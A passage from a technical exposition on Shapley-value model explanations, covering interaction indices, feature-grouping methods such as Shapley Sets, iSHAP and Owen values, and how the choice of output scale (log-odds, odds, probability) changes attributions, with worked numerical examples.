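With a conditional value function, dependent features can create interactions that the model does not have, so even a sum can need a higher-order explanation. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example $f=x_1+x_2$, where the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$. The pair then has a dividend of $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$, and an explanation of order one no longer recovers the model.

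If the order is too low, different models can still get the same explanation. At order two, Faith-Shap gives $x_1x_2x_3$ the same scores as

$$-\tfrac16(x_1+x_2+x_3)+\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)$$

at the input (1, 1, 1). The ambiguity of the Shapley value has moved from pairs to triples. Someone who sees only the scores of order two cannot tell whether the model contains a three-way product.

### Cost and estimation

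An explanation of order two contains 55 scores for ten features and 5,050 for 100 features. An explanation of order three contains 175 and 166,750, respectively. Calculating the scores exactly for $d$ features usually takes $2^d$ evaluations of the value function, regardless of the explanation's order.

The open-source package *shapiq* makes these calculations easier. It can compute 18 indices and related quantities exactly for small games, and it includes several approximation methods for larger ones. For decision trees, it uses the tree's structure to avoid evaluating every coalition. To help researchers test approximation methods, Muschalik and colleagues published exact scores for 2,042 game configurations. They also stored the values of all coalitions for games with up to 16 players, because a single 16-player game can require 65,536 evaluations.

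The number of model evaluations needed to approximate interaction scores depends on the index. Tsai and colleagues estimated pair scores for a language model that judges 15-word film reviews and for a model of bank-marketing data with 17 features. To reach the same accuracy, Faith-Shap needed about 890 evaluations for each model. The Shapley–Taylor index needed about 2,800 for the language model and 7,400 for the bank-marketing model, and the Shapley interaction index needed about 4,000 and 10,400. But Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random orders, so some of the difference may come from the estimation method.

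Interaction scores can be useful. In one review that began "I have never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair scored +0.818. Two separate Shapley values would have mixed the effect of the pair with the effects of the individual words.

Estimating high-order interactions is also a statistical problem, because errors in the averages over background data carry over into the scores. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among $k$ features. They used between 100 and a million samples for each average. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating its size would have taken far more samples. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order interactions that did not exist in the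 function.

### Using interactions to estimate ordinary Shapley values

Two papers from 2026 instead use fitted interactions to estimate ordinary Shapley values from fewer evaluations. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) replaces the original game with a simpler, $k$-additive game, in which no set of more than $k$ players has an interaction. The method evaluates a sample of coalitions, fits a $k$-additive game to the results by weighted least squares, and returns the fitted game's Shapley values.

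Pelegrina and colleagues prove for $k$ up to 3 that this method gives the exact Shapley values once the sample includes every coalition, even if the original game has interactions among more than $k$ features. On six data sets with 9 to 14 features, $k=3$ was generally the best compromise. Lower values of $k$ gave too poor a fit, and $k=4$ needed more evaluations before the method could start. The fitted game also contains interaction scores, but they leave the use of these to future work.

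*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends Kernel SHAP in a similar way. It fits a polynomial in the on-off switches $z_i$, with whichever interaction terms the analyst selects, and then divides each interaction's coefficient equally among the features in it. The estimates approach the true Shapley values for any selection of terms. If the selection contains all interactions up to order $k$ and the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Faith-Shap scores of order $k$. PolySHAP thus computes an interaction explanation before reducing it to one score per feature.

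Fumagalli and colleagues also explain why a common sampling trick works so well. In paired sampling, whenever one evaluates a coalition, one also evaluates its complement, which contains all the other features. They prove that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs, provided the sample is large enough to fit the pairs. A short calculation suggests why. In the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, the product for a pair becomes linear:

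$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1$$

An additive fit can therefore account for pairwise interactions without modelling them. In experiments on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, PolySHAP with paired sampling improved on Kernel SHAP only when it included three-way interactions. The gains were smaller in games with 60 or more features. With 101 features, a model with all interactions up to order three has 171,801 terms, but the experiments allowed at most 20,000 evaluations.

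Neither method answers the objection about separability, because both reduce the error in estimating the Shapley values, while critics object to the values themselves. For $x_1x_2x_3$, either method returns 1/3 for each feature even when it has no estimation error.

### How far interaction scores answer the criticism

Reporting interactions addresses an important part of the criticism. If each of a model's interactions involves only a few features, a list of moderate length can describe the game exactly, and readers can see which features work together. How often trained models meet this condition is an empirical question. When they don't, the choice of interaction index can completely change the conclusion.

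A majority vote of three features outputs 1 if at least two are present. At order two, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, so the output seems to come entirely from interactions. n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair, so the same function seems to have no interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer the first answer. They also criticise the Shapley interaction index for giving an unintuitive −2 to the three features together. But −2 is the dividend of the full set, because each pair alone produces 1 and the three pairs would add up to 3, while the output is only 1. Their own Shapley–Taylor index also gives −2 at order three.

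Tsai and colleagues use an example with eleven workers. One worker alone produces nothing. A team of two or more produces 1 per worker, minus 0.1 for every pair in the team. At order two, the scores are:

| Index | Each worker | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

The interaction between two workers is zero, positive or negative, depending on how the index weights their discrete derivatives. The derivative is 1.9 when no other workers are present, because neither can produce anything alone. It is −1.1 with one other worker present and −0.1 with two or more. Tsai and colleagues argue that Faith-Shap is right because its scores are close to the 1 per worker and −0.1 per pair in the formula. This is a good reason to prefer it for describing teams of most sizes, but unlike Shapley–Taylor, it describes a single worker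 incorrectly.

By Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem, the three efficient indices agree if there are no interactions above the chosen order. If they disagree, the order is therefore too low for an exact explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence that the order is high enough, since the effects of several larger interactions could cancel.

Raising the order removes the disagreement, but it makes the explanation harder to read. Bordt and von Luxburg divide each interaction equally among the features in it, then draw one bar per feature and colour its parts by the size of the interactions they come from. The chart shows whether a model relies on large interactions but, as they point out, it generally doesn't show which features interact.

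A product of many inputs is hard to explain at any order. With ten inputs of 1 and a baseline of zeros, n-Shapley values of order two give −0.4 to each feature and 1/9 to each of the 45 pairs. It is hard to see from these 55 numbers that the output is zero unless all ten features are present. At full order, the explanation is a single score of 1 for all ten together, which is short and correct but does not divide the credit among them.

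Likewise, for the product of three centred inputs at (10, 1, 0.5), the full-order explanation gives 5 to the set of all three and zero to everything else. Readers can see that the output depends on all three inputs together, which the equal Shapley values don't show. But they still can't see how much the slopes differ.

A different baseline can make the explanation of a product more detailed. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the first feature gets 9, the third gets −0.5, and the pair gets −4.5. Readers can now see that the first feature raises the output and that the third lowers it, by more when the first is large. Every set containing the second feature still gets zero because that feature is at its baseline value, even though the output depends on it. More interaction scores cannot correct this, because the game only contains the model's outputs when each feature is at either its baseline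 or its actual value.

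## Grouping features that cannot be separated

Interaction indices add scores to an explanation. One can also do the opposite and give interacting features a single score together, so that nobody has to divide what they produce jointly. Sivill and Flach do this in their method, Shapley Sets. It sorts a model's features into non-separable groups and gives each group $G$ the value that the group has by itself, measured from the value of the empty coalition:

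$$\varphi_G=v(G)$$

For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the first feature gets an attribution of 1 and the pair {2, 3} gets 2. The groups are easy to see in a formula this short, but for a trained model, an algorithm has to find them by evaluating the model.

### Finding the groups

Two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if their joint value differs from the sum of their separate values. Shapley Sets therefore checks whether

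$$\bigl|v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B)\bigr|>\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. With a baseline value function, the algorithm draws both the input and the baseline at random from the data, because the groups should describe the whole model and not one prediction.

Sivill and Flach took the search procedure from large-scale optimisation, where engineers want to break a problem with a thousand variables into small problems that they can solve separately. Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge (2017), in *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization*, test one variable against all the others at once. If they find no interaction, the variable forms a group of its own. Otherwise they split the others into two halves, test each half, and keep halving the parts that interact until they reach single variables. These join the group, and the enlarged group then goes through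 the same test against whatever remains. Take a function similar to their example:

$$x_1^2+(x_2-x_3)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2$$

The variable $x_1$ interacts with no other variable. The variable $x_2$ interacts with the set {3, 4, 5, 6}, and repeatedly halving this set finds $x_3$. The group {2, 3} interacts with {4, 5, 6}, and the same search adds $x_4$. The group {2, 3, 4} doesn't interact with {5, 6}, so it is complete. The last test finds that $x_5$ and $x_6$ interact, so they form a group.

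For $x_1+2x_2x_3$, two tests are enough to find the groups. Comparing {1} with {2, 3} gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so $x_1$ can be separated from the other two features. Comparing {2} with {3} gives 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ must be grouped.

Sun and colleagues show that the procedure needs fewer than $6n\log_2 n$ function evaluations for $n$ variables. With 1,000 variables that is under 60,000, whereas testing every pair takes at least 500,501. Once the groups are known, each new explanation needs only one further evaluation per group. Each evaluation takes one run of the model if the value function uses a baseline, but a conditional value function requires estimating an average each time.

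A nonzero result proves that two sets interact, but they can also interact when the result is zero. For example, in $x_1x_2-x_1x_3$, $x_1$ interacts with both $x_2$ and $x_3$. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the two interactions cancel, so the test of {1} against {2, 3} gives 0 and the algorithm wrongly separates $x_1$. Exact cancellation is unlikely when the values of continuous features are drawn at random, but it can easily happen with yes-or-no features.

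### Why a group's value is its Shapley value

Sivill and Flach prove that their scores are Shapley values of a game in which the groups are the players. If the groups really are separable, group $G$ adds the same amount to any coalition $T$ of other groups:

$$v(T\cup G)-v(T)=v(G)$$

The Shapley value averages these identical contributions, so it equals $v(G)$. The four axioms hold between groups, and the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and its reference value.

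The same equation justifies an interventional reading for whole groups. If all of a group's features return to their baseline values, the prediction falls by exactly the group's score, whatever values the other groups take. The score doesn't determine the effect of changing only one member. With a baseline of zeros, the pair $x_2, x_3$ scores 2 at (1, 1) in both $2x_2x_3$ and $0.9x_2+0.9x_3+0.2x_2x_3$, but returning $x_2$ alone to zero lowers the first function by 2 and the second by 1.1.

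Shapley Sets contributes the grouping of features. With a baseline, anyone who already knows the groups can get the same scores by adding up the ordinary Shapley values in each group.

With a conditional value function, Shapley Sets also groups features that are related only in the data. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model uses one feature and ignores another that always equals it, and each gets a conditional Shapley value of 1/4. Shapley Sets groups the two and gives the group a value of 1/2, the same as the feature the model uses would get without the copy.

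Comparing the groups from both kinds of value function can show where an interaction comes from. Suppose the model is $x_1+2x_2x_3$ and $x_1$ is always proportional to $x_2$ in the data. The baseline value function still separates $x_1$ from the other two features, while the conditional one merges all three.

### The experiments

Sivill and Flach first tested whether the algorithm finds interactions in a model. They used seven independent features, 100 random inputs, and three functions with known groups:

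| Function | Error of Shapley Sets | Error of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0+\dfrac{x_1}{2+x_4}+2x_2x_3+\sin(2x_5+x_6)$ | 0 | 0.335 |
| $2\,\text{sgn}(x_0)+\text{sgn}(x_1x_2x_3)+\text{sgn}(x_4x_5x_6)$ | 0 | 1.143 |
| $2x_0x_2x_3+4x_4x_5-3x_1^2-x_6$ | 0 | 0.540 |

(Here sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.) The zeros show that the algorithm found every group correctly. The comparison with Shapley values means little, because the "true" score of each feature was defined as the value of its whole group. For $2x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the "true" score was 2 for each feature, and no single-feature scores can match that and still add up to the output of 2. Adding up the exact Shapley values within each group would also have given an error of zero.

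A second experiment tested dependence in the data. It used a linear function of five features, one of which was a multiple of another. For a model of boosted decision trees, the average errors were almost the same, 0.071 for conditional Shapley Sets and 0.073 for conditional Shapley values. When Sivill and Flach added a copy of one feature to the data, the error of the Shapley values rose to 0.150, while that of Shapley Sets was 0.074. This result is better evidence for Shapley Sets, because the copy had no effect on the function that generated the data.

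The third experiment used models trained on three standard data sets and had no known truth to compare with. Sivill and Flach deleted the feature or group with the highest score and measured how far the prediction remained from the reference prediction. A smaller distance counts as better:

| Data set | Shapley Sets, interventional | Shapley Sets, conditional | Kernel SHAP | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
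| Boston | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Diabetes | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| Correlation | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.072 |

The paper reports that Shapley Sets had the lowest score on every data set, but the printed score for TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees) on the diabetes data contradicts this. That score may be a misprint, since its standard deviation of 0.082 is close to Kernel SHAP's 0.085.

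A more serious problem with this test is that it deleted whole groups for Shapley Sets but one feature at a time for the other methods. If an algorithm put all features into one group, deleting that group would return the prediction exactly to the reference and give a perfect score of 0, although the explanation would be useless. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that the varying number of deleted features may make the measure less reliable, but they give two examples in which deleting more features did not always bring the prediction closer to the reference. A fairer test would delete the same number of features for each method.

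They also measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the prediction. On the diabetes data, the average gap was 0.021 for the interventional version of Shapley Sets and 0.017 for the conditional one, compared with 0.004 for Kernel SHAP. If the groups were separable and the values exact, there would be no gap, so the algorithm probably missed some interactions. Sivill and Flach blame the choice of $\varepsilon$.

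### Groups that grow too large

Shapley Sets returns a single score for $x_1x_2x_3$, equal to the change in the prediction. The score shows that the model cannot be split, but Sivill and Flach don't consider it a useful explanation.

A sum of products can also cause this problem. In $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, the shared feature $x_2$ links all three inputs into one group, which scores 2 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Scoring pairs instead would give 1 each to {1, 2} and {2, 3}. In a model with many features, a few such links can merge all of them into one group.

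Engineers have the same difficulty with optimisation problems whose parts share variables. In *Decomposition for Large-scale Optimization Problems with Overlapping Components*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2019) stop enlarging a group once it reaches a chosen size, which cuts the chain at a shared variable. With a limit of two, starting from $x_1$ gives the groups {1, 2} and {3}, while starting from $x_3$ gives {2, 3} and {1}. Either cut may be good enough for an optimiser, but an explanation would depend on the arbitrary choice of starting variable, and its scores would no longer add up to the output. For example, the groups {1, 2} and {3} have values of 1 and 0, although the output is 2.

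The threshold $\varepsilon$ causes a similar problem. In the rent model with an interaction, the area alone added 120 euros, the distance alone 48, and the interaction 8. If $\varepsilon$ is below 8, the two features form one group with a score of 176. If it is above 8, they get separate scores of 120 and 48, which leaves 8 euros unexplained. Most readers would probably find the separate scores more informative.

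Sun and colleagues' 2017 method sets the threshold $\varepsilon$ to a trillionth of the smallest absolute output among ten random inputs. This sometimes failed even on test functions with exact formulas. On one fully separable function, the threshold was too low and the algorithm put all the variables into one group. On two other functions, it was too high and the algorithm missed interactions. The 2019 version calculates the threshold from the largest rounding error the computer could have made. This is sensible for detecting whether an interaction exists, but a trained model may contain many real interactions that are too small to be worth reporting. Sivill and Flach found that a threshold proportional to the size of the output worked well with the interventional version, but that the conditional version's groups varied widely.

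### Groups chosen in advance

Analysts can also choose the groups themselves. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group as one player and apply the ordinary Shapley formula. They suggest grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence. In their example, a model predicts insurance claims from 23 features, which they sort into personal information, driving record and car. For a driver with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the driving record raised the predicted risk substantially. With 50 features in five groups, single-feature Shapley values require over ten trillion times as many terms as group values. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, lets users supply such groups.

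A model may still have interactions between groups of features, and the Shapley formula divides these between the groups. Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' Shapley values if the model is separable between the groups and the groups are statistically independent. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, the features of $x_1x_2x_3$ can be split into {1, 2} and {3}. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values for features 1 and 2 add up to 2/3. When the two groups are the players instead, each gets 1/2.

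*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses this game to prove that the summed scores can change even if the game between the groups stays the same. Its second game produces 1 if the third feature is present together with at least one of the first two. Both groups are still necessary, so the game between them is unchanged. But the single-feature scores are now 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so the pair's total falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The sums therefore depend on how features work together inside a group, which someone interested only in the groups may want to ignore.

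Jullum and colleagues also compared the two calculations in simulations with ten features. For linear models, the differences grew with the correlation between features, and adding products of features from different groups had no effect. For a model with terms of the form $ab+ab^2+a^2b$, they reported large differences even with independent features. But each term involves only two features, and both calculations split a pair's dividend in half, so the exact scores must agree. The reported difference probably comes from estimating the averages with random samples.

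The Owen value, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, keeps a score for every feature but takes the groups into account. The groups first divide the total among themselves by the Shapley formula, and each group then divides its share among its members. Equivalently, one averages each feature's marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of a group arrive directly after one another. For a feature $i$ in group $G$,

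$$\phi_i=\sum_{T}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v(T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup S)}{K\binom{K-1}{t}\;g\binom{g-1}{s}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $T$ is any union of $t$ other groups, $g$ is the size of $G$, and $s$ is the size of $S$. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with the groups {1, 2} and {3}, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The third feature's score is twice that of each other feature only because the analyst put it in its own group.

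For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ with the correct groups, the Owen value gives (1, 1, 1), the same as the Shapley value. The two agree whenever the groups are separable, because a feature's marginal contribution then depends only on members of its own group. The Owen value therefore doesn't resolve the objection about separability. Its scores differ from Shapley values only if the groups interact, and then they depend on how the features were grouped.

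Grouping features is popular for images mainly because it requires less computation. According to its documentation, the SHAP software calculates Owen values from a hierarchy of features, in which large groups contain smaller ones. For a balanced hierarchy, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

Recent work tries to choose better groups of pixels. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the fixed hierarchy with one that adapts to the image. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, build groups from the edges of objects and merge smaller regions step by step. They compared their method with seven variants of SHAP on five image data sets and one tabular data set, and report more precise attributions and shorter running times. These results suggest that sensible boundaries matter in practice,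 but they don't show that the groups are separable, since an object's outline may not match how a model combines pixels.

Grouping features by statistical dependence can remove the need to choose between the conditional and interventional value functions. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) cluster features using a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships. They prove that the two value functions give the same group scores if the groups are independent. But features that are independent in the data can still interact strongly in the model, as in Kumar and colleagues' product.

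### Searching for a partition

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, complain that most methods take the groups as given and offer little theory on how to form them. A method called iSHAP makes this choice an optimisation problem. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, look for the partition $\Pi$ of the features that minimises

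$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}$$

with the average prediction set to zero. The first part measures how far the groups' separate values are from adding up to the prediction. The second charges a price $\lambda$ for every pair of features that share a group. Without this price, putting all features into one group would always be optimal.

For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, keeping the three features separate gives a loss of (3 − 1)² = 4. Grouping the second and third gives a loss of $\lambda$, and grouping all three gives $3\lambda$, so the search finds the right groups for any $\lambda$ below 4. For $x_1x_2x_3$, grouping all three features gives a loss of $3\lambda$, and keeping them separate gives a loss of 1. If $\lambda$ is above 1/3, the features stay separate. They then get their ordinary Shapley values, because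 iSHAP scores its groups with the Shapley formula.

Unlike the threshold in Shapley Sets, the penalty $\lambda$ lets the method ignore a small interaction without losing it from the total, because the Shapley formula divides whatever remains between the groups. In the rent example, a partition into single features has a squared error of 8² = 64. If $\lambda$ is higher than 64, area gets 124 and distance gets 52, which add up to 176. But the user still has to choose $\lambda$, and a suitable value depends on the units of the output. If rent were in hundreds of euros, the squared error would be only 0.0064.

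Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so Xu and colleagues first rule out most of the groupings. For each pair of features, they measure the interaction in a sample of coalitions and use a t-test to check whether its average differs from zero. They connect the pairs that pass and allow only groups whose members are linked by these connections. An exact search can then handle up to 32 features within an hour. A faster version, which starts with single features and repeatedly merges the groups whose union improves the objective most, can handle hundreds of features.

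However, averages can hide interactions. In a majority vote of three features, any two features have an interaction of 1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. If both cases are equally common in the sample, the average is zero and the test rules out any grouping. The objective can also miss interactions. For $x_1x_2-x_3x_4$ at an input of all ones, the output is 0, and each feature on its own also has a value of 0. The objective therefore does not penalize leaving all four features separate, even though the function consists entirely of interactions.

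Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on randomly generated functions with known groups, where it recovered the groups more accurately than n-Shapley values did. They also tested whether the scores help predict new outputs. They built inputs by taking each feature at random from one of two existing cases, then added up the corresponding scores and compared the total with the model's real output. All methods were nearly perfect for linear models. On a credit data set, iSHAP explained about 90 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 60 to 70 percent for SHAP, n-Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. This is stronger evidence for grouping than the deletion test, because a method cannot do well merely by deleting more features.

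In one case from Xu and colleagues, a model correctly predicted that a 55-year-old Covid-19 patient with high blood pressure and diabetes would survive. SHAP gave high blood pressure a positive score of 7.1 percentage points, which is odd for a known risk factor. iSHAP put age, blood pressure and diabetes in one group with a positive interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that these conditions matter less to the model for a 55-year-old than for the mostly older patients in the data. n-Shapley values also contained this information, but it was spread over 2,516 numbers that took half an hour to compute.

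iSHAP chooses new groups for every prediction, so a flat at exactly the average distance can get separate scores while another flat gets a joint one. Each feature can still belong to only one group. For $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, the search has to merge all three features, cut one of the two links, or leave everything separate. Xu and colleagues plan to let a feature take part in several interactions.

### Detecting products

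For models such as $x_1x_2x_3$, Sivill and Flach propose searching for a wider kind of separability. A function is multiplicatively separable if it is a product of functions that share no inputs. Optimisation researchers have algorithms that detect this property. *A Composite Decomposition Method for Large-Scale Global Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews and extends them.

The basic method is to take the logarithm of the output, which turns a product into a sum, and then apply the usual test for additive separability. For example, the function $(x_2^2+1)(x_3^2+1)$ equals 1 when both inputs are 0, 2 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 4 when both are 1. The ordinary test gives 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which indicates an interaction. The same test on the logarithms gives ln 4 − ln 2 − ln 2 + ln 1 = 0.

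The logarithm fails if anything is added to the product, as in

$$x_1+(x_2^2+1)(x_3^2+1)$$

Tian and colleagues therefore first subtract the function's value at half of $x_2$ from its value at $x_2$, which cancels the term $x_1$. At $x_2=1$, the difference is $(2-1.25)(x_3^2+1)$. This is a pure product again, so taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. The test takes eight evaluations per variable. It shows only that $x_2$ enters through a factor that multiplies some function of the other inputs. For example, $x_2$ passes the test in $x_2x_3+x_3^2$ because the subtraction also cancels the second term, although the whole function is not a product of one factor per input.

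Their algorithm also looks for variables that can be optimised independently even when the function is not additive in them. This broader notion of separability is less useful for attributions. For example, $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ counts as separable because the best value of each input does not depend on the other. But at (3, 4) with a baseline of zeros, the function equals 3 with only the first input, 4 with only the second and 5 with both, so the interaction is 5 − 3 − 4 = −2.

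The logarithm also requires every factor to be nonzero, but in Kumar and colleagues' product of centred inputs, every factor is zero at the baseline. An algorithm could find the three separate factors by testing the function at other points, but it would still need a new rule for scoring them. At (10, 1, 0.5), each input alone has a value of zero, so the rule $\varphi_G=v(G)$ would give each input a score of 0, although the prediction is 5.

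## Changing the output scale or building the model from products

Grouping interacting features means giving up their separate scores. Grouping is sometimes unnecessary, because the features interact only on the scale used for the model's output. The most familiar case is a product of positive numbers, whose logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

### Taking the logarithm

For a product of two inputs at (10, 2), with a baseline of (1, 1), the Shapley values are 13.5 and 5.5, or 71 and 29 percent of the increase. On a logarithmic scale, the output rises from ln 1 = 0 to ln 20, which is about 3.00. The first feature contributes ln 10, or 2.30, and the second contributes ln 2, or 0.69, regardless of which is added first. The game is therefore additive on this scale, and the shares are 77 and 23 percent.

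On the original scale, the scores divide the increase in output among the inputs. Exponentiating a score on the logarithmic scale gives the factor by which that input multiplied the output, about 10 for the first input ($e^{2.30}$) and about 2 for the second ($e^{0.69}$). The logarithmic scores therefore support an interventional reading. Returning the first input to 1 divides the output by 10 whatever the value of the second, although the size of the drop on the original scale depends on the second input.

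The two scales give almost the same answer if the factors are close to 1. In the shop whose revenue rose by 1,600 euros, the number of customers grew by a factor of 1.2 and their average spending by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the 1,600 euros in proportion to the logarithms of these factors gives about 496 and 1,104 euros, compared with 500 and 1,100 on the original scale.

Taking the logarithm does not help with Kumar and colleagues' centred product, because its factors are zero at the baseline. It can also create interactions in other models. For example, the linear rent model is additive in euros, and taking the logarithm of its output removes that additivity.

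### One classifier, several explanations

Common scales for a classifier's output include probability, odds and log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression adds the features' effects on the log-odds, so it multiplies their effects on the odds.

Suppose a bank's logistic regression gives a reference applicant a 10 percent probability of default, which means odds of 1/9. Another applicant has high debts, which triple the odds, and missed payments, which multiply them by nine. This applicant's odds are 3, so the probability is 75 percent. The bank declines anyone above 40 percent, so it declines this applicant.

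| Output explained | Reference | Debts only | Missed payments only | Both | Score for debts | Score for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Odds | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Probability | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 20 points | 45 points |
| Decision (1 = decline) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The debts get 33 percent of the credit for the log-odds, 38 percent for the odds, 31 percent for the probability and none for the decision. If the bank declined only applicants with a probability above 60 percent, both features would be necessary, so each would get half the credit for the decision.

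Log-odds scores are the natural choice for someone who wants to know how strongly each feature counts in the model, because here each feature's score does not depend on the other features. But they are hard to translate into risk, because adding one unit of log-odds can raise a probability from 50 to 73 percent or from 98 to 99.3 percent. A bank estimating its losses needs the probability, and a rejected applicant may care only about the decision.

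The odds are a less obvious choice, but they are easier to compute with than probabilities. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that their fast formula for products works on the odds of a logistic regression, whereas calculating exact Shapley values for its probability is #P-hard in general, even with independent features. (#P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem.)

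In the table, no feature's score changes sign between scales, because debts and missed payments never lower the risk. When the scores use averages over background data, their signs can differ between scales. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show this for logistic regression and for the probit model, which converts a linear score to a probability with the normal distribution function. (This is a different Kumar from the one who proposed the product example.) They derive formulas for two independent, normally distributed features, which they rescale so that the linear score is $\beta_0+x_1+x_2$ and both features have mean zero.

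Explaining a probit model's probability instead of its linear score can change both the ranking of the features and the sign of an attribution. Suppose the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. With $\beta_0=0$ and the input (1, 1.3), the attributions for the linear score are 1 and 1.3, so the second feature is more important. For the probability, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give 0.265 and 0.224, so the first is more important. With $\beta_0=1$ and the input (−0.2, 0), the first feature's attribution is −0.2 for the linear score but +0.086 for the probability.

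The sign changes because the probability is a curved function of the linear score. When the average linear score is positive, uncertainty about a feature lowers the average probability, because the curve flattens towards 1. Learning the feature's value removes this effect, so the expected probability can rise even if the value is slightly below average. Attributions for the probability therefore depend on how widely the features vary, while those for the linear score depend only on the features' averages.

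Kumar and Chandran also find that when the model's output is a decision, the attributions jump at the threshold. With two features, a tiny change that turns a rejection into an acceptance shifts each feature's attribution by 1/2.

Even on the log-odds scale, the result depends on whether one averages before or after converting to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on an unknown feature. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is about 74 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

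Averaging the log-odds keeps a logistic regression additive under an interventional value function, but averaging the probabilities and then taking the log-odds generally does not. Sudjianto and Burakov need the second method because they want to measure evidence about default. For instance, if learning an applicant's credit-card balance raises the assessed risk from 10 to 20 percent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the evidence is ln 2.25, or 0.81.

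Some classifiers have an output scale that clearly suits them. Naive Bayes, for example, adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, with a suitable reference distribution, these contributions differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every individual. But a boosted-tree classifier can also have interactions on the log-odds scale, so converting its output to log-odds removes only the interactions that the conversion to probabilities introduced.

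### Learning the transformation

If nobody knows which scale makes a game additive, one can try to estimate it. She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, proposes a method called Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression. It looks for an increasing function $T$ and one number $\gamma_j$ per feature such that, for every coalition $S$,

$$T\bigl(v(S)\bigr)\approx\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j$$

The empty coalition has value zero, and $T(0)=0$. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (10, 2) with a baseline of (1, 1), the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2} have values 9, 1 and 19. The function $T(v)=\ln(1+v)$ turns these into ln 10, ln 2 and ln 20, and the fit is exact because ln 10 + ln 2 = ln 20. Squaring also gives an exact fit for $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ at (3, 4) with a baseline of zeros. It turns the values 3, 4 and 5 into 9, 16 and 25, and the interaction of −2 disappears because 9 + 16 = 25.

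The method minimises

$$\sum_S w(S)\Bigl(T\bigl(v(S)\bigr)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\Bigr)^2$$

with the same weights as the regression that produces Shapley values. At most $s$ of the numbers $\gamma_j$ may differ from zero, which keeps the explanation short. Their squares must add up to 1, because otherwise setting everything to zero would be a perfect solution. Each $\gamma_j$ can be converted back to the original scale as $\beta_j=T^{-1}(\gamma_j)$.

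The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. With the transformed values $T(v(S))$ fixed, it moves the $\gamma_j$ in the direction that reduces the error. It then keeps the $s$ largest in absolute value, sets the others to zero and rescales the result so that the squares add up to 1. It repeats this until the numbers settle.
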